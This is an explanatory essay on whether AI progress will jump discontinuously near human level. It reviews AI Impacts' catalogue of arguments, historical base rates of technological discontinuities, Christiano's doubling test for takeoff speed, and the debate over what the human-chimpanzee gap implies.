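# Will AI progress jump near human level? The arguments for a discontinuity and how they hold up

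## What counts as a jump, and the eleven arguments for one

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can, though writers define the threshold differently. They also disagree about how AI will progress near that level. Some expect progress to stay continuous, with each system somewhat better than the last, even if new systems arrive very quickly. Others expect a discontinuity, or jump, in which a single advance puts AI well above its past trend.

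Much of the written argument goes back to one web page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by Katja Grace. She co-founded AI Impacts, the AI forecasting research project that published the page on 23 February 2018 and last updated it on 26 May 2020. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she started the collection because the debate had gone on for years without changing many minds, and much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations. She gathered eleven arguments for a jump near human level and gave counterarguments to each.

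Overall, AI Impacts knew of no compelling argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare. It still called the matter "an open question", because many people who had thought about it disagreed. On the disagreement, Grace wrote that she was "probably missing things".

AI Impacts first asks how often large jumps happen in technology, concludes that they are rare, and only then asks whether AI is special. So an argument for a jump in AI has to explain why the mechanism it describes has not made jumps common in other technologies, or why AI has so much more of that mechanism.

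### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump in years. It takes the trend up to the last record, calculates how many years that trend would have needed to reach the new record, and subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure doubles every two years, and a new system is 32 times better than the last record, which was set a year earlier. That is five doublings, or ten years of progress, so the jump is nine years. In general, if a measure doubles every T years, an advance by a factor R that comes t years after the last record is a jump of T × log₂(R) − t years.

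AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that grows steadily by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. In its historical work, collected in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large. It calls a large jump a large robust discontinuity if it also departs clearly from a well-established trend.

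This way of counting has odd consequences. A field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has not jumped, because the years of waiting are subtracted from the total. The same improvement also counts for less where progress is already fast. A 32-fold improvement is worth ten years if the measure doubles every two years, but fifteen months if it doubles every three months. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve that the researcher fits to the earlier data. AI Impacts puts the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

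Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but uninteresting, and AI Impacts treats such cases separately. It expects miles per dollar to improve less smoothly for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and less smoothly for scooters than for transport as a whole. With a broader measure, it is more likely that something else already did the job nearly as well.

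Grace's own example was computer chess, where she saw a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. The data came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other on standard machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measured the same ratings again and found a jump of four years, in 2008, part of which was probably due to hardware. The association had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one around the time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 rating points. Even a five-year jump would be half the size of the smallest that AI Impacts counts in its historical work, but this one stands out because the rest of the chess curve is so regular.

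### Level, growth rate, speed and date

Arguments about a jump tend to get mixed up with arguments about other things. A jump in level is what the definition above captures: the measure lands far above its trend, and may then carry on at the old pace. A change in growth rate is a bend in the curve, and it can happen with hardly any jump. AI Impacts found that land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year after them. That is some ninety times faster, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of one straight line through the whole series. (Split the series into several lines, and jumps of 12 to 25 years appear.)

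The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. This argument also concerns growth rate. AI Impacts concedes that the loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step is only a little faster than the last, but lists it because fast enough growth would look much like a jump to the people living through it.

Progress can be continuous and still alarmingly fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are close in height but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The post discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

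Whether AI progress jumps is a separate question from when human-level AI will come. It could arrive smoothly in two years or with a jump in forty. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. Takeoff is the passage from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. She would measure its speed by how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI does the scientists' thinking, counted in years of progress at the old human pace.

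"Slow takeoff" sounds like a long wait. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon complains that people have misunderstood each other in arguments for years as a result. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout a smooth takeoff.

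### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who published his own critique of the arguments for a jump at the same time as Grace, did much to popularize the term. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes world growth far faster than any in living memory. Nick Bostrom had used "slow" in *Superintelligence* only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

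Christiano argued that slow takeoff means more change sooner. If weaker AI transforms the economy before the most powerful AI exists, then in his words "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a jump, called this phrasing disingenuous in the commentary on Christiano's essay that precedes their conversation in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). People who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later, counting from today. Both can be right, because Christiano compares two worlds where superintelligence arrives on the same date, and the slow one does change earlier. Yudkowsky replies that the date isn't fixed, since it depends on how AI scales, which is part of their disagreement.

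AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked estimates of world output for growth too abrupt to meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, meaning that the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates that old are sparse, but a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

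However, the test is not very good at detecting jumps. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can progress gradually and still fail the test if it is a small part of the economy until late. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the other 99% grows at 3%. Total output is about 1.06 times its starting level after one year, 1.21 times after two, 1.72 times after three and 3.67 times after four. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by less than 80% in the four years before that. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though AI followed the same exponential curve throughout.

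The opposite error is also possible. AI could jump in ability while the economy takes years to absorb it, and the four-year doubling would then come first. Yudkowsky distrusts output as a measure for a related reason. He expects regulation and slow adoption to hold growth near its usual rate until an AI can bypass them, and then he expects the world to end too quickly for anyone to record a doubling. The test is useful for Christiano's purpose of asking what the world will look like when very powerful AI arrives, but it is not a substitute for measuring AI itself.

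### A steep curve that looks like steps

In a reply to both critiques, Lukas Gloor raised a case that is also hard for AI Impacts' definition. It involves a graph of general intelligence against the inputs to AI, such as computing power and better algorithms. The curve has no breaks, but it becomes very steep near human level. Nobody sees the whole curve, only the systems that developers release, say, every two months, and each is far above the last.

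Suppose a measure has been doubling every two years, then speeds up to doubling every half month. The next release, two months later, is four doublings ahead, or sixteen times better. That is eight years of progress on the old trend, so by the definition the jump is seven years and ten months. The release after that is another jump of the same size. Then the jumps stop, because AI Impacts' rules let the researcher start a new, faster trend at the third point after two surprises in a row. Someone inside the company who tested a version every half month would have measured each step at a little under two years. The size of the "jump" therefore depends on how often one tests, which would not be the case for a true single advance.

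Grace has explained that she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous one, not a sudden change while a single system trains. In that sense, Gloor's curve does produce jumps, at least for the public. But steep growth causes them, rather than a single insight or a magic threshold.

AI Impacts says jumps matter partly because they could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one party dominate all others, or to a single critical deployment, one occasion when somebody puts a vastly more capable system to use. It says both arguably require a large discontinuity, so the importance of planning for them depends on how likely one is. Gloor doubts that a discontinuity is necessary. If two months of progress are worth enough, a project two months ahead might gain a decisive advantage even if progress is continuous.

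In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo defended a similar view by analogy with historical cases. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he found one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. Cotra says that a six-month lead in AI probably is decisive if it translates into a lead of centuries in weapons. Whether it does depends on how steep the curve of progress is and how far apart the competitors are. A jump would make such a lead easier to get, so it matters whether one is coming, but a competitor could still gain that lead without a jump.

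### The catalogue

The eleven arguments overlap. AI Impacts judges brain scaling together with hominid variation, treats "train vs. test" as a special case of deployment scaling, and calls the human-competition threshold a variant of payoff thresholds. For most entries, it also names evidence that would change its view. The only entry it did not assess is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games.

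| Argument | Why AI might jump | AI Impacts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid variation | Humans achieve vastly more than other hominids after a short stretch of evolution | Weak for now |
| Brain scaling | If slightly larger brains bring much greater ability, more hardware may do the same for AI | Weak for now |
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Counterargument holds for now |
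| One algorithm | Intelligence may depend on one simple insight, which someone could find all at once | Weak |
| Deployment scaling | Once one human-level system exists, a huge number of copies can follow at little cost | Rests on a confusion |
| Train vs. test | Finding a design takes far more computing power than training or running it, so hardware for a great many copies will be ready | Weak, though a stronger form may exist |
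| Starting high | The first system of a new kind may arrive already far above what earlier systems could achieve | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero | One system's mastery of several games may itself have been a jump | None; claim not investigated |
| Uneven skills | A system good enough to replace a human at the hardest part of a task will far surpass humans at other parts | Countered, barring new evidence |
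| Payoff thresholds | A small technical gain may bring a very large gain in value or power | Weak for now |
| Human-competition threshold | Going from slightly worse than humans to slightly better may multiply the value of AI | Weak |

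## How often technologies jump

In 2018 AI Impacts based its claim that large jumps are rare on a small and unfinished collection of cases. It had verified about five in which one advance equalled more than ten years of earlier progress, and knew of several other likely ones. The verified cases involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. AI Impacts left out measures that nobody was trying to improve, because one rich enthusiast could make such a measure jump without any change in technology.

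Because jumps are rare, AI Impacts starts with a low probability of one in AI. It also uses their rarity to answer several of the eleven arguments. AI will be cheap to copy, but so is all software. It may depend on one simple idea, but people have had many simple ideas before. It will replace humans at whole tasks, but new technologies replace old ways of doing things all the time. Jumps have been rare despite all of this. If they turned out to be common, AI Impacts would lose some of its counterarguments as well as its low starting probability.

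### The ten large jumps

By April 2020 the collection was much bigger. The researchers looked for developments that might have been abrupt, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then chose measures with usable historical data and compared each new record with the earlier trend, usually a straight line or an exponential.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at that pace. Whether a jump also counted as robust was judged by eye.

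They went through 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events caused a large robust discontinuity in one or more of them.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
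| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
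| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these are odd comparisons for a world-changing technology. According to Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, the *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its holds were never full and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible earlier but not worth building. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster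 for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

Some famous inventions, however, caused little or no clear jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data were too poor for the researchers to call the jump robust. Book production exceeded its trend after the printing press, but not by much more than in other centuries around that time.

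Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year. They made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that jumps, particularly large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier treated the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the team then kept finding jumps where it was not especially looking for them.

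### From a count to a probability

At a rate of 0.001 a year, a given trend has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of a large robust jump within twenty years. This is the simplest way to get a starting probability for AI from the study, but other methods can easily give different answers from the same data.

Counting by record instead of by year gives a higher estimate. If a measure of AI sets one new record a year for twenty years, and each record has a 1.4% chance of being a large robust jump, the chance of at least one such jump is about 25%. Counting more than one measure also raises the estimate. At the yearly rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten independent measures jumps within twenty years. Real measures of AI tend to move together, which puts the chance for ten of them below 18%, but the 2% applies only to a single trend picked in advance.

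The way AI Impacts chose its trends pushes the count up. It offered a bounty for examples of abrupt progress, and people suggested the cotton gin and the *Great Eastern* because they looked abrupt. The 32% is therefore the share of suspected jumps that were confirmed, and AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The count also depends heavily on measures of speed across the Atlantic, which account for four of the ten events.

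But the yearly rate is biased downward, because some of the trends include thousands of years of mostly sparse data and slow progress. Nine of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987, so a rate for modern times alone would be higher. The figure for AI could therefore be above 2%, even if 32% is probably too high for an arbitrary technology.

The choice of measure matters even more. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as measuring a "product feature", a desirable trait of a usable object that is not the main reason for having it, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, counting the non-robust ones, against 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two jumps between them, neither large. Three measures came close to overall value, including costs, and had no jumps, though Grace warns that these were hard to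 measure and that some jumps could have been missed.

If that pattern holds for AI, jumps should be most common in narrow scores and least common in overall usefulness. The pattern fits AI Impacts' view that people put the most effort into what they most want, which leaves fewer easy gains to make all at once. But Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions the project had not yet studied, and six trends is a small sample.

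Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on the scale used to measure progress. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, examined the time it takes to travel around the Earth. The first circumnavigation by aircraft, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend measured in days, but 40.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as equal progress. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 27.5 years ahead on the halving scale but only one year ahead on the scale in days, where the trend line would soon have reached negative travel times.

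### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace also noticed, without measuring it carefully, that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at least once, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until around the 1987 jump, when it began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. The annual gain in the airspeed record went from 16 miles per hour to 129 with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that was 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids within about a century.

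Some of this overlap may come from widely spaced records, which can make a steeper trend look like a jump, as in Gloor's example of AI releases. Either way, an apparent jump is often the start of a faster period, so it would be a mistake to expect the old pace to resume afterwards.

World output has grown much more steadily than most single technologies have improved. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over some period before it first doubles in a quarter of that time. AI Impacts found only two doublings too abrupt to pass this test. They took 6,000 and 1,000 years, and both were over by 3000 BC. At the pace of growth just before the first, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. Even the Industrial Revolution was gradual enough to count as slow. The doubling that has come closest to failing the test since 3000 BC took place in the three centuries after 1300. Output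 had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before it, but it passes because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

The smooth history of world output is weak evidence for gradual AI progress, because both gradualists and Yudkowsky would predict it. Yudkowsky counts world output among the processes that stay smooth even when their inputs are discontinuous.

### Which technologies AI resembles

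A better base rate would come from technologies that were not chosen for looking abrupt. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read about each, and judged that 19 had plausibly jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big (24% of the 50 technologies). Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, or 4 in 50, and rounded this to about 10%.

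The judgments in *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) are quick and personal. Sempere counts aviation as a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which describes the inventors but doesn't measure the jump. An AI Impacts researcher commented on the post that AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies where Sempere saw a plausible big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three of the seven.

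Sempere concludes that jumps are "not uncommon", while AI Impacts reports an "extremely low base rate", but their yearly numbers are closer than these descriptions suggest. Counting from 1750, or from a technology's beginnings if later, and leaving out printing, the average wait for a first big jump was 88 years. Sempere turns this into roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that jumps at all. If only one technology in ten does, the chance of a large robust jump within twenty years is again about 2%. For AI, Sempere raised the chance that it jumps at all to 30% and the yearly chance if it does to 2%, which gives about 10% over twenty years, but admitted that there was nothing principled about the adjustment.

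One commenter on Sempere's post thought the exercise was nearly useless because, with enough archives and hindsight, someone can always find a variable that rose smoothly, even for the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups. European ships, for example, may have improved steadily, but their effects on the Aztecs were abrupt. Sempere replied that gradual improvement did not rule out a jump. Radar went through several successively better versions during the Second World War, and Sempere still counted it as a jump because progress was so fast.

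Yudkowsky has a related complaint about Christiano's essay, which he calls "one very long filibuster". As he sees it, Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, finds some reason why each counterexample doesn't apply, and then returns to the default as if he had shown it to be right. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, and DeepMind's programs AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. And he imagines an opposite essay that takes a fast takeoff as the default and shows, one by one, that the arguments for a slow one are inconclusive.

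The complaint is fair, because an argument that fails to prove a jump does not by itself show that progress will be smooth. But it applies more to Christiano's essay than to the AI Impacts study, which names its smooth cases, publishes its data and counts fission weapons as one of the largest jumps on record. A count like that would give a reason to favor one essay over its mirror image, provided that AI is comparable to the technologies counted.

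Christiano thinks some technologies are better comparisons for AI than others. He told Yudkowsky that it is easier to improve things people have spent little money on, and that he expects enormous spending on every technology relevant to powerful AI. That would make AI more like a mature industry than like the Wright brothers' workshop. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano relies mostly on this comparison in his essay but never argues for it. He thinks the step to general intelligence will look like the first aeroplane that flew, or the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, however large the industry around it is.

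Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky on these questions, would compare AI with fields whose main input is becoming exponentially cheaper. Few of AI Impacts' cases are like that. The price of computing power has halved roughly every couple of years for decades, while the price of steel did not fall that fast when engineers were building longer bridges.

This creates a problem for AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps. In a measure that doubles every two years, a hundred-year jump is fifty doublings, an improvement by a factor of about a quadrillion. The chance of that is tiny, but much smaller jumps could change the world. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project spending a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. That is ten thousand times as much, but at the rate AI computing power was then growing, it amounted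 to slightly under four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to record as even a moderate jump.

In *Are there simple changes to chimps...*, a post about how easily animals could have developed culture, Ngo also argues that AGI may arrive discontinuously "specifically because humans are dumb in certain ways" and take a long time to find simple improvements. People have presumably been just as slow with bridges and explosives, so the historical rate of jumps already includes some of this effect. AI would be more prone to jumps only if missed improvements pile up faster than they did in other fields. Cheaper computing might cause this, if the computing power available to researchers grows faster than their understanding of how to use it.

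How much weight the base rate deserves depends on how good the specific arguments about AI are. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI progress jumps as if it doesn't would raise a 2% starting probability to 17%, and a 10% one to 53%. A low base rate is therefore a good answer to arguments that would apply just as well to audio players or steamships, or that rest only on AI's importance, but a weak answer to arguments about something that AI has and other technologies lack. The low base rate of jumps also gives little reason to doubt a sharp acceleration, since 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had one.

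## The comparison between humans and chimpanzees

The best-known reason for thinking that intelligence differs from other technologies is the human lineage itself. AI Impacts calls the argument "hominid variation". It has four steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and they are still alike in most of their biology.
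2. Humans have transformed the planet and travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.
3. A small change in the design of a mind can therefore bring an enormous change in what it can achieve.
4. AI may go through such a change too, and then a small technical advance would make it vastly more capable.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a "small" change. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately from a common ancestor for six million years, or some 300,000 generations. The species in between are extinct, so comparing only the living species leaves out the intermediate stages. Simple stone flakes go back at least 2.5 million years and carefully shaped hand axes 1.8 million, according to *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012), so other human species had skilled technology long before ours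 existed. Even people who expect a jump in AI accept that the brain changed gradually, but they claim that these changes had a sudden effect.

AI Impacts has two replies. The first is that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for engineering, and by that standard it is unclear whether humans surpass earlier hominids by more than those hominids surpassed other animals. If someone had selected for what humans are good at, a chimpanzee-sized brain might have supported a humanlike but somewhat worse mind. The second reply is that humans may owe their success to much better groups, not much better individuals, because language lets people share their inventions.

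A commenter on *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, gives a reason to doubt the first reply. Humans look extremely successful even in terms of reproduction, since there are about eight billion of them and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. But nearly all of the growth in human numbers came after farming began, about 12,000 years ago, and natural selection cannot favour a trait because of the population it will support hundreds of generations later.

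AI Impacts rated the argument weak but named findings that could revive it. One would be that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of mental ability, and that evolution could plausibly have been selecting for those measures, even indirectly. Another would be that individual ability, more than the sharing of innovations, explains human success. (It also asked how brain size relates to intelligence, which the next section takes up.)

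### Christiano's argument about selection

Christiano worked out the point about evolution in more detail. Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument.

Natural selection among chimpanzees only weakly favors skill at technology, science or accumulating knowledge, so simple changes could plausibly make chimpanzees much better at these things. When circumstances change and selection starts to favor a neglected skill, that skill can improve very quickly. Evolution also doesn't select for traits because they will matter many generations later. It acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly steadily.

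Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the argument with an analogy in the comments on Ngo's post. Suppose a physicist who already knows a lot of mathematics takes up abstract algebra for a new project and masters it quickly. The physicist's skill in algebra leaps suddenly, but their skill in physics does not. We can infer from the leap that the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra before, but we can infer little about whether people learn algebra in leaps.

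Christiano also argued that his story limits how strongly the human case supports a jump in AI. Suppose there was a 25% chance that evolution would produce something like the human leap for these reasons alone, even if intelligence improves smoothly whenever somebody selects for it. The leap is then at most four times as likely in a world where intelligence is prone to jumps as in a world where it isn't. That could raise a 2% starting probability of a jump to at most about 8%, or a 10% one to about 31%. Yudkowsky answers that theories built to explain away a few awkward data points often have a low prior probability. If Christiano's story has a probability of only 5%, the 2% starting probability could rise to as much as 29%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how plausible the story is, and Ngo is one of the few people to have tested it closely.

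### Could chimpanzees easily have had culture?

Ngo identifies two claims in the argument. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a 50% probability. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their systems, which he gives 30%. He calls these numbers very rough.

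He concentrated on culture because intellectual work depends heavily on other people's knowledge, and because an early form of culture is easier to picture than an early form of science. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general mental and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations.

The explanation that best fits Christiano's argument, to which Ngo gave 45%, is that culture would have been useful but selection did not favour it. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener. Speakers may also lie, and listeners who learn something useful may give nothing in return. Ngo's difficulty with this explanation is that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps starting among relatives. If chimpanzees could evolve altruism, it is unclear why they could not also have evolved a little culture.

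He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before those other abilities do. Either would make a sharp rise in AI ability more likely, since a system could improve for a long time with little result and then gain a great deal from one more skill.

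To show how culture could become useful abruptly, Ngo imagined a skill that passes from one person to the next. If each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability p, the chain averages 1/(1 − p) people, including the first. That is 10 people at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest gain in accuracy, from 90% to 95%, therefore doubles the time available for somebody to improve the skill or combine it with another.

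Ngo took the idea from Lewis and Laland, whose evidence comes from a computer simulation. Each simulated group started with two of ten possible basic cultural traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invented a new basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss represented inaccurate copying. Lewis and Laland found that small changes in accuracy can lead to cumulative culture without any major change in brain architecture. Combining traits mattered less than accuracy, and inventing new ones hardly mattered. The simulation has a built-in tipping point because every event is either a gain or a loss, so a group tends to lose its culture if losses make up more than half of all events.

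The tipping point moves in a slightly more realistic model where people learn from several teachers. In Ngo's chain each person has one teacher, so any skill eventually dies out unless copying is perfect. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) shows that a skill can last indefinitely if the chance of copying it from one teacher, multiplied by the number of teachers, exceeds one. With two teachers each, learners need better than 50% accuracy. At 45% the skill disappears, while at 55% it settles at about a third of the population, according to the paper's equation. But going from 90% to 95%, as in Ngo's example, only raises the share from 98.8% to 99.7%. The paper also reports that accuracy as high as 90% is rare among humans and rarer still in other animals.

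So small gains in copying can have very large effects, but only near a threshold, and nobody knows where our ancestors stood relative to it. This supports the idea that a small change can matter enormously. It gives less support to the claim that the same would happen in AI, because in these models a population's stock of skills crosses the threshold without any individual becoming much cleverer.

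Shah thought Ngo had asked the wrong question. He wrote that simple changes must have existed, because humans evolved. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He also proposed a thought experiment, close to their central disagreement, in which somebody breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than ours was, at least if the breeder also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt as ours.

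### Could AI developers miss something similar?

Even if evolution neglected culture for a long time, Christiano's argument fails if AI researchers are likely to neglect something equally important. Ngo thinks they might, because the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

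The base rate already reflects good ideas that researchers in other fields overlooked, but Ngo thinks important ideas are easier to miss in AI because people do not design modern systems in detail. They set up a training process that adjusts the system automatically, and they understand neither the process nor its product very well. Cheaper computing may also make late discoveries more abrupt, depending on how computing power and insight combine. If one can replace the other, steady growth in computing power keeps progress going between insights. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea that would have brought a modest gain with one decade's computers brings a much larger gain with the next decade's. Ngo suspected that AI was moving from the first case to the second, but was very uncertain.

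He also questions whether developers select for usefulness. They may have to train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. Training could then miss valuable abilities for much the same reason that evolution did. Christiano had already accepted that selection can shift suddenly within one training run, but he did not think this happens to the research community as a whole, which can compare finished systems and keep the useful ones. Ngo thought this plausible so far, but expected the problem to grow as systems become more general.

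Shah objected that none of this makes developers like evolution, because the comparison depends on what they reward rather than how clever they are. Even if developers searched as blindly as evolution does, he would expect continuous progress as long as they judged systems by their usefulness, because a system with a little of the important ability would be a little more useful and they would keep it.

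This seems right only where partial versions of an ability are useful. Christiano's argument requires weaker versions of the important abilities to be worth having, and somebody to build them. It doesn't require developers to find every good idea promptly, though Ngo's wording suggests it does. An overlooked idea causes a jump only if it delivers most of its benefit at once when somebody finds it.

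One commenter pointed out that if Christiano needs both claims, and they are independent, Ngo's 50% and 30% leave only a 15% chance that Christiano is right. The commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of the debate is less certain to be about the right thing and leaves out more of what matters. A simpler reason is that AI might not repeat the human leap even if Christiano's explanation of it is wrong.

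### What evolution shows to be possible

Yudkowsky thinks the focus on what evolution selected for misses the main lesson. He argues that humans' existence, however it came about, shows that a slight change to a chimpanzee-like mind can produce one that copes with a far wider range of problems. In his words, the space of possible designs has places "where you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Evolution works by adding genes, and not very many of them separate humans from chimpanzees, so if humans gained so many new abilities at once, some fairly compact change must have produced them all.

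On this view, chimpanzees are of little use for engineering because their minds are not general. Human brains were selected for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, not for building nuclear plants, but they turned out to be general enough to master physics, chemistry and metallurgy once people had added ideas that needed no new biology. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their effect on the world.

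He concedes that the curve should look somewhat different when people select for generality directly. He also finds it very plausible that AI will first become general while its design is still simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he says Christiano needs much more than that. Christiano needs a kind of AI that is general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself dramatically, and he needs several years to pass before anybody builds something better.

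Humans and chimpanzees show that similar designs can have very different effects. The comparison is weaker evidence about the order in which developers will find designs, which determines whether progress jumps. The 10% figure is also misleading, because people living 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours and did not have 10% of humanity's present effect on the world either. A large part of the gap opened long after the biological change, as knowledge and population grew.

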